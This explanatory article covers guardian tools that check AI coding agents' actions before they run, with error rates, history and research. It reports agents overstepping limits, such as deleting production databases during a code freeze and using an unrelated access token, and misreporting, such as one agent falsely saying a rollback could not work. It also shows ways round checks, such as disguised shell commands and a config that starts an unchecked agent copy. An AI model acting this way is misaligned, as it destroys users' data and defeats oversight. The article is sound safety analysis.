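# Guardian tools that check an AI agent's actions before they run

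## What a guardian tool is and where it sits

A guardian tool is a program that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The agent proposes an action, such as a shell command, a database change or a message to a customer, and the guardian allows it, blocks it or hands the decision to a human. Such tools spread through software development during 2026. Anthropic includes one in its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI includes one in its own, Codex. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start with the check switched on.

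An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model by itself only produces text. Scott Logic's *Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026) describes how a surrounding program, the runtime, offers the model a list of tools, the model requests one, and the runtime executes the request. An action is one tool call with its exact arguments. The arguments matter because the same tool can delete a scratch file or a customer database.

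The guardian sits between the agent's request for an action and the action's execution. It runs separately from the agent, as its own program or model call with its own instructions, but it can use the same model.

### One action, from request to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Each developer keeps local branches on their own machine, where deleting one affects nobody else. The team shares remote branches on a server, so deleting one removes it for everybody. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a delete command.

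With a guardian in place, the listing runs because it changes nothing. The agent then proposes `git push origin --delete` followed by branch names, and the runtime holds the command. The guardian receives that exact command and some record of the session, most importantly the user's own words. Anthropic gives three reasons to block the command: the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

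The runtime then returns the refusal and the reason for it to the agent as the result of its tool call. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the refusal includes an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Here it could delete a few local branches, or show the user the list of remote ones. If the user replies that the remote branches should be deleted, the agent can propose the deletion again, now with clear permission in the record.

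Handing the decision to a human is called escalation. Claude Code escalates after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so that an agent cannot keep trying variations until one passes. A guardian is said to fail closed if it refuses an action when the check itself breaks down. The first version of OpenAI's reviewer did this after a timeout, a failed start or a malformed answer.

Most actions don't need review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran within preset limits and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

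### How a guardian differs from other safeguards

A sandbox enforces limits on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the Codex default, in which the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace and network access is off. This sandbox blocks both deleting a remote branch and uploading finished work, whatever the user intended, because both need the network. Once the user allows a connection to the server, both can go through, because the sandbox has no information about what the user asked for. Codex combines the sandbox with a guardian that reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

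Fixed allow and deny rules match a command against a pattern. A deny rule on `git push --delete` stops the deletion in the example, but it also stops a deletion for which the user has named each branch to delete. It doesn't stop a short Python script that sends the same request to the server. An allow rule for everything beginning with `git` lets the deletion through. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a page about a monitoring tool for coding agents, similarly notes that the danger of a `git push` depends on what the agent pushes and where. Rules and guardians differ partly in degree. A rule set that also checks the state of the repository and the user's permissions works as a guardian, and some guardians consist only of such rules.

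Text filters scan what enters or leaves a model for content such as abusive language, secrets or planted instructions. A filter wouldn't help in the branch example, because the request is innocent and the command contains only branch names. It would help if a file in the repository contained a hidden instruction to delete the branches. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting text in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent. Anthropic runs such a filter alongside its guardian and adds a warning to suspicious tool results before the agent reads them.

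With human approval, the runtime shows the user the command and waits. The user knows best what "old branches" meant, so an attentive user stops the deletion, but many users are not attentive. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's guardian blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with a team's real repository. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

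Safety training shapes what the agent proposes. A well-trained agent might ask whether the user meant remote branches, and then no deletion would reach the guardian. But training produces a tendency, which nothing in the computer enforces. Anthropic trains its models for safety, and the attempt to delete the branches still happened. Trębacz and colleagues draw this distinction between training and enforcement for the Codex mode without a sandbox, where the model has learned to obey policy but the local environment imposes no rules. They add that an agent optimized to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate reviewer.

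Review after the fact relies on logs and monitoring dashboards. It would show the team which session deleted the branches and help them restore what they could from colleagues' copies. It would not have stopped this deletion, but it might prevent the next one if somebody tightens a permission.

A guardian is limited by its coverage, the share of consequential actions that reach it. Security engineers have long used the term "reference monitor" for a check that no access can bypass, and guardians come close to that standard to varying degrees.

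### The two error rates

A guardian can let through an action that it should block, or block one that was acceptable. Each error has its own rate:

- Miss rate = (actions the guardian allows but should block) ÷ (all actions it should block)
- False-block rate = (acceptable actions the guardian blocks) ÷ (all acceptable actions)

Many sources call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. An escalated action counts as blocked here, since it does not run until a human decides. The following counts are invented.

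| | Guardian allows | Guardian blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,811 | 189 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, and the false-block rate is 99 ÷ 9,900, or 1%. Even with a false-block rate that low, more than half of the 189 blocks were mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for the two rates, because this guardian gets 9,891 of 10,000 decisions right, while one that allowed every action would get 9,900 right.

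Changing a guardian to wrongly block fewer ordinary actions usually makes it miss more dangerous ones, and vice versa. Anthropic's guardian begins with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's first published tests, that filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check on the actions the filter had flagged cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls. Real dangerous actions are scarce, so the miss rate came from only 52 of them, and a single case changes it by about two percentage points.

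Both rates also depend on correct labels for what the guardian should have blocked. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. This fell to 90.2% when the test included more categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because it rated them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions. Some of the misses may therefore reflect disagreement about the labels.

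### Where the idea came from

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices faced an earlier version of the problem when they had to make safe use of components too complex to verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published an answer in 2001, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes the design, known as Simplex, as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, restates the rule for when to intervene. The system checks whether a command from the complex controller would keep the resulting state within the stability margin, not whether the command is correct. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest.

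Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the simpler, long-proven control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Part of this carries over to agents. A guardian can check whether the team could recover from deleting the branches without judging whether that is the best way to tidy a repository. The fallback is also often easier, because a coding agent can do nothing, while an aircraft in flight cannot. The stability margin is harder to transfer, because control engineers can calculate it but no equation can determine which branches a team still needs.

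The name "guardian" has a separate history. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) called for "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI systems that would oversee the operational ones. They argued that operational systems keep learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, are opaque even to experts, and make many choices on their own, so no human could follow the changes in real time. They proposed several kinds of guardian. Interrogators and auditors would investigate past decisions, enforcers would push for compliance with a regulation, and "ethics bots" would infer a person's moral preferences and pass them on to that person's machines. The kind most like today's tools was the monitor, which would operate in a self-driving car and keep it from learning to speed.

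They did not think a guardian had to be more intelligent than the system it oversees. A household circuit breaker, for example, is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances connected to it. Their answer to the question of who guards the guardians was that humans should have the final say over both the guardian and the system it oversees, and be able to switch off either.

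The consultancy Gartner (2025) made "guardian agents" a product category with three roles. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track actions so that a human or another AI can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is running. In the branch example, a reviewer might read the agent's closing summary, a monitor would record the deletion, and only a protector could prevent it. Gartner's term is broader than "guardian" meaning a check before execution, so a product sold as a guardian agent may not block anything.

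Gartner also forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. Gartner is a consultancy that was promoting the category, and its announcement gives no method for the forecast. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that businesses spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on such tools.

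In March 2026, OpenAI's *Add guardian approval MVP*, a change to the source code of its widely used product Codex, introduced a reviewer named "guardian" that could read files but not alter them. It scored each request for risk from 0 to 100 and approved those below 80. Within days OpenAI removed the name from user-facing text, and in April it released the feature as Auto-review, though the reviewer's policy is still in a folder called "guardian". Microsoft has since adopted the term publicly. Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026) reported in October that the company's new controls can reduce an agent's permissions, block its operations or require human approval.

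### Three demands, and a fourth

Under the proposal for coding and operational agents, every action should be sane, beneficial and non-destructive. A sane action makes sense given the task and the actual state of the system. For example, a pattern meant to match old branches should not also match one that a colleague updated this morning. A beneficial action advances the user's goal enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A non-destructive action does not permanently destroy anything of value.

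An action can meet all three demands even if the agent had no right to take it. Suppose every old branch on the server has already been merged into the main branch. Deleting them loses no work, makes sense and leaves the repository tidier. But they may belong to colleagues who want them kept, and the user may have meant only local branches. In another, starker case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Reading a token destroys nothing, and finding one might well have let the agent finish the job, but the token could have been issued for a different task.

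Authorization therefore has to be a fourth demand. The authorization scope is the set of actions and targets that the user has permitted, explicitly or implicitly, and any action outside it is out of scope. An agent that takes such an action while sincerely trying to finish the task is usually called overeager. DZone, a site for software developers, describes a similar requirement for guardians of on-call agents, which respond to outages. The guardian must confirm that each action matches the incident and that the environment, the service and the blast radius (everything the action can affect if it goes wrong) are within approved bounds.

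The fourth demand also loosens the third. A user who asks to delete a specific unmerged remote branch is requesting something destructive, but is usually entitled to it. OpenAI's reviewer therefore considers the user's intent and, according to Trębacz and colleagues, approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. One exception is that Anthropic's guardian is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

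## Why a separate check was proposed

The argument for a separate check has four premises. Agents do serious damage in ordinary work, even when nobody is attacking them. People cannot review every action. Agents judge their own actions poorly. A separate check is not so burdensome that people turn it off. If all four hold, something other than the user and the agent should decide whether an action runs, unless ordinary safeguards such as narrow credentials and backups already provide enough protection.

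### Agents do damage with no attacker present

In two widely reported incidents, an agent deleted a company's live database. The first happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and according to SaaStr's own account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies.

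The development version of Lemkin's app shared a database with the live version, though he had assumed they were separate, so a command issued during development destroyed live data. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked", is much weaker evidence, because a language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one whether or not it describes the cause.

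A guardian that could read the conversation might have stopped the command without knowing anything about the database, because the user had banned all changes. The problem would have been harder to detect from the command alone, because deleting tables is routine in a development database, and this database was used as one.

The second incident happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave a detailed account the next day:

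1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. To do so it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes.
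4. The agent sent Railway a single request with the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

On Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the rest by Sunday. Its chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

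Nothing in the request to Railway showed that the volume belonged to production, but a guardian could have caught the problem without that information, because the request specified the `volumeDelete` operation and nobody had asked for a deletion. With a record of the agent's earlier steps, a guardian could also have identified where the token came from. It would have needed access to the request, though, which the agent sent with `curl`, a general-purpose program for web requests, rather than a database tool. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation described guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but his account doesn't establish whether that feature was on.

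Two incidents, known largely from the people who suffered them, are thin evidence of how often this happens. To measure it, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 small tasks for *Overeager Coding Agents*, all of which an agent could finish without overstepping. They tested four coding products with various models in about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products deleted that file. Across all the tasks, agents took overeager actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, had the lowest rates.

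These rates don't represent everyday work, because every task contained a trap and Qu and colleagues ran the products with their permission checks off. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% across 10,000 harmless runs, but its method deliberately favored the tasks that most often triggered the behavior. The experiments do establish that the behavior can occur without an attacker and in more than one product. Anthropic describes a less artificial case from its own work. In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The company's guardian flagged the commands before they ran.

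### People cannot review every action

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many users approve single commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not show whether users are paying attention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of all commands. People may also reject plans because of taste rather than danger. To measure attention, somebody has to plant a command that a careful user would refuse.

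Anthropic's study compared how often 1,053 paid testers and auto mode, Claude Code's guardian, stopped dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior was of interest. In each session, researchers changed only the text of one permission prompt to show a dangerous command, so the command never ran. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

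Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts once they have seen too many. Fatigue cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about five in six. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may not have cared because they were not working on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain the decline either, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

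Anthropic looked at sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponded to deleting rows from a production database. Actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

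Unlike the testers, these users had their own work at stake. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions under auto mode, its percentage falls without anyone being safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic reports no comparison of the model's grades with human ones.

Researchers outside the AI companies have found similar habits, mostly through surveys and interviews. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.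 Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

Many developers avoid the permission prompts, so for them the realistic alternative to a guardian is no review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts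 a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

Another option is to ask people fewer and better questions, but something would still have to pick out the few actions worth asking about, and that is already much of a guardian's job. The figure for plans suggests that users do engage when the question is about the whole approach. Wu and colleagues also cite usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not stopped supervising. However, a plan may leave out actions that the agent decides on later. If Crane had approved a plan at the start of the PocketOS task, the plan would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent turned to that only after the credential failed.

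### An agent is a poor judge of its own action

The simplest automatic check would be to ask the agent whether its next action is safe. OpenAI does not rely on this, partly because the agent is under pressure to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate model call with one narrow job is easier to evaluate, monitor and improve.

The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. After the agent deleted a database volume, Crane asked it for an explanation. It quoted this rule, reasoned that the deletion was far worse than the rule's examples, and listed the other principles it had violated. The model could apply the rule correctly when asked about it, but had not done so before acting.

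Experiments have found the same gap. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models under pressure to meet performance targets. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate query, to judge its own misaligned runs. Of the eleven models with such runs, seven rated at least 82% of theirs as unethical. Grok 4.20 did so for 46 out of 49. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has models judge possible actions instead of completed runs. It gives a model the same scenario and options twice, once as an observer who judges and once as the agent who acts, and measures how far the two answers diverge.

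*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) traces how such a violation develops. Agents rarely defied a constraint right away. As they met more obstacles, they began to describe a hard constraint as a negotiable guideline. When the researchers removed the urgency from the prompt, agents refused when they reached the same dead end.

Much of this research concerns ethical dilemmas and business targets rather than shell commands. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to what a guardian does. They had ten models rate code changes and computer actions, and varied where each item appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presented the item in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own output, either in the same turn as the rating or in the turn before.

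In one coding test, the model ranked a working change above a broken one 99% of the time when it rated them in a fresh context, but only 89% of the time when it rated each change in the same turn it wrote it. In a test with prompt injection, models were five times as likely to approve a compromised change when it appeared as their own work. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce this bias. The code's position in the conversation had a large effect on the bias, but telling the model that it had written the code had little.

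Khullar and colleagues found these failures relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. The same model can therefore be both agent and guardian, in separate calls, although a new context doesn't remove blind spots that both calls share. The study's tests were short and simple, so the size of the bias in a session of several hours is unknown.

Better training might close the gap between judgment and action. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs in the benchmark with performance targets. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one set of tests covering one kind of pressure, and Crane was using what he called the flagship model when he lost his database.

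One drawback of a separate reviewer is that it has less information than the agent. The agent has read the files and error messages, while the reviewer receives only what the runtime passes on. For example, the command `git reset --hard` may discard a day's uncommitted work or nothing at all, depending on the state of the repository. Anthropic now gives its guardian that state before it decides whether to allow such a command. The reviewer therefore needs the relevant facts from the session without the agent's bias toward its own plan.

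### A separate check costs little enough to use

People will turn off a guardian that is slow, expensive or obstructive. OpenAI keeps the cost down by sending only a small share of actions to its reviewer, which at release was GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues report that with the reviewer, Codex sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than with manual approval. They acknowledge that Codex is still slower than with no checks. Anthropic says its guardian uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and in August the company stopped charging subscribers for them.

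Mistaken blocks are the other drawback. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% in its first tests, which works out to an average of one mistaken block per 250 ordinary tool calls. A block doesn't have to interrupt anyone, because the agent often finds another way to do the task, as it did in more than half of cases at OpenAI. At the payroll company Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial.

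Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is weak evidence that the guardian raises output, because the customers chose auto mode themselves and the most active teams may have adopted it first. The increase does suggest that the check is not a serious obstacle for them.

### Whether narrow access and backups would be enough

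An experienced engineer might see both database deletions as failures to follow ordinary practice. A development session should not be able to write to live data, and a token for managing web domains should not be able to delete disks. On this view, fixed limits solve the problem, and a guardian is an unreliable substitute for them.

That is largely right for these two incidents. Replit now gives the agent a separate development database and, for most apps, lets it read production data only through a read-only copy. According to SaaStr's account, separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely. At PocketOS, a token limited to the staging environment should have made the request fail, but Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited in this way. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer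 tokens for a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose.

A sandbox would have been less certain to help. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if it blocked connections to Railway or kept the agent from reading the file with the token. At Replit, the database was part of the agent's intended working environment, so a sandbox around that environment would have let the command through.

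Backups saved the data in both cases, but PocketOS's clients still went a weekend without their bookings. The false claim about rollbacks also nearly kept Lemkin from recovering his data. At PocketOS, a delay before erasure would have worked better than a backup. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but the older route the agent used erased them at once. Railway has since added the delay to that route too.

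These measures do not prevent other kinds of damage. Separate databases do not enforce a code freeze, as SaaStr notes, and the agent had violated the freeze repeatedly before it touched the database. To enforce the freeze, somebody would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to edit code and restore it later. Backups cannot undo a leak. In another case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Some jobs also need dangerous permissions. An agent that manages a computing cluster must be able to stop processes, and the credential that lets it stop a stuck process also lets it stop a colleague's training run.

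Fixed limits also depend on people setting them correctly. Crane did not know what his token could do, and later said he had thought he was protected. A guardian could have caught the unrequested deletion despite that mistake.

A guardian could also have missed the action. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed after reading Anthropic's results that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands. He puts more trust in keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Crane asked for stronger limits outside the agent: tokens restricted to particular operations, backups stored elsewhere, and a confirmation step for destructive requests that an agent cannot complete by itself. The case for a guardian is therefore strongest for actions that these limits must allow. Even for those actions,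 Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

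## Telling whether an action is destructive

How destructive an action is depends on its reversibility and its blast radius. Reversibility is how fully somebody can restore the earlier state, counting the time and cost of doing so. Blast radius is how much the action can affect. Permanently overwriting a scratch file is irreversible but affects almost nothing, while restarting every server in a company affects a great deal, though the damage may last only minutes. Whether the user asked for the loss matters for deciding if the action is authorized, but it doesn't change how destructive the action is.

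Both come in degrees. PocketOS recovered its data within two days, but by then people had already stood at rental counters without a booking.

Anthropic combines reversibility and scope in the 0-to-10 scale it used to grade flagged sessions. A fully reversible action confined to the local workspace scores 0, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scores 10. A single number makes ranking easy, but a middling score could mean either a small permanent loss or a large temporary one. A backup beforehand would prevent the first, while the second calls for narrowing the action's target.

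*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a guardian for shell commands and other tool calls, assesses whether an action can be undone separately from how far its effects reach. If nobody can undo the action without outside help, such as a backup or a support ticket, its risk is at least "high". The risk then rises by one level for each step outward, from the project's own files to the user's, the system's and other machines.

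### Measures from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them for results, needed a mathematical definition of damage. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed comparing what the agent can still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about after doing nothing:

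Penalty = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

The sum runs over every possible world state s, and |S| is the number of such states. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s, from 0 (never) to 1. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. Because of the "max", only losses in reachability add to the sum.

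Suppose a disk holds two files, A and B, and nothing can restore a deleted file. The disk has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. While both files exist, the agent can reach all four. Deleting A puts two out of reach, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Deleting both files puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. If the disk had a recycle bin that always worked, every state would stay reachable and the penalty would be 0, as long as R does not depend on the extra steps needed to restore a file.

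The formula therefore reflects both reversibility and the size of the loss. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Training subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette but does not need to break a vase to cross a room.

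*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, a method based on goals instead of states. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, probably because breaking things interferes with many goals at once. The method penalizes gains in this ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

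Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds laid out like a board game. The measures don't transfer directly to a production server, for several reasons:

- **Size.** The exact formula requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. A single one-kilobyte file has 2^8192 possible contents.
- **Simulation.** The baseline requires a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The gridworld experiments used a perfect simulator, and nobody has one for a server with live customers.
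- **Inaction as the standard.** If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then costs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An agent that responds to outages has the same problem, since a collapsing service is a baseline that excuses a lot of damage.
- **Value.** The formula weights all states equally, so it has no way to rank customer records above a disposable cache. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, but somebody would have to supply or learn them.

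In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the comparison with a cautious default action but replace the hard-to-compute values with scores from evaluators such as smaller models. A guardian can make a rougher version of this comparison, between what the team could still restore if the action ran and what it could restore otherwise. This requires facts about the particular system.

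### Why the text of a command is not enough

The same command can be routine or disastrous:

| Action | Little to lose | Much to lose | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively delete a folder | Build output that a tool can regenerate | Links inside the folder lead to live files | Where the links lead |
| `git reset --hard` | Everything is committed | A day of uncommitted edits | The repository's status |
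| Drop a database table | A test database that a script rebuilds | The production database | Which database the connection reaches |
| Kill processes | One stuck process | Training jobs across a cluster | How many processes match, and what they last saved |

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The work included rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. The agent wrote a cleanup script whose recursive delete treated the junctions as ordinary folders,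 followed them into the live files and deleted those too.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository beyond recovery, and there was no remote backup. The details are uncertain because all the coverage goes back to one Reddit post that has since been removed. The mechanism is still plausible and doesn't require any unusual intent. A reviewer who read "delete the old test environment" would have had no reason to object.

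Sometimes a command's target changes between the text and its execution. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a script from OpenAI's Codex that was meant to remove Python cache folders. It passed a path from PowerShell to `cmd`, an older Windows command interpreter. The two treat a backslash before a quotation mark differently, and the script wiped the user's F: drive. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes a command to delete a small temporary folder that appears to have emptied the whole workspace. The target may have been lost in a similar way between the same two interpreters. Both incidents are users' own reports, and the forum post gives only the most plausible explanation.

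Whether `git reset --hard` destroys work depends on whether Git has stored it. A developer can usually recover committed work after a reset, but Git has no copy of edits that nobody staged or committed. The blog post *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, collects three separate reports of such losses between 25 April and 8 May 2026.

Whether dropping a table is destructive depends on which database the agent is connected to, and that database's label can be wrong, as Lemkin found on Replit. A guardian that relied on the label "development" would have made the same mistake he did.

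Killing processes across two thousand pods at Anthropic was dangerous mainly because of the scale. Killing one stuck process is ordinary maintenance, and the cluster often restarts it automatically. The agent's queued deletions would also have ended training jobs, which can resume from their last checkpoint but lose everything computed since. A ban on killing processes would have stopped this action, but also a lot of useful work. Anthropic does not explain how auto mode detected the danger.

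### Parsing and unwrapping

A guardian has to start by working out what a command's text would do, even though the text alone cannot establish whether the action is destructive. It splits the command into the program, its options and its targets, and then looks for further commands inside. For example, `bash -c "cd /tmp && rm -rf build"` contains two commands in a quoted string, while the commands that `python cleanup.py` would run are all in a file that the guardian must open.

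AgentTrust does part of this with text patterns:

1. It rewrites a shell command using nine techniques that undo common disguises. For instance, `r=rm; $r -rf /` becomes `rm -rf /`, an order to delete everything on the machine.
2. It checks every version against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and keeps the most severe verdict.
3. It compares the action with earlier ones in the session, looking for seven known sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out.
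4. If the rules leave the case ambiguous, it can ask a language model.

Yang chose text rewriting over a full parser for the shell language because a full parser is complex and tempts developers to run embedded commands to see their output. However, text rewriting misses some commands disguised with deep nesting.

Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 cases in six categories, such as file operations and leaked credentials, and on 630 more that he wrote after freezing the rules. He compared it with a list of 50 patterns, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails framework and the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a short safety prompt. Warnings on acceptable actions count as false alarms here, even though they don't stop the action.

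| Method | Miss rate, 300 cases | False alarms, 300 cases | Miss rate, 630 cases | False alarms, 630 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
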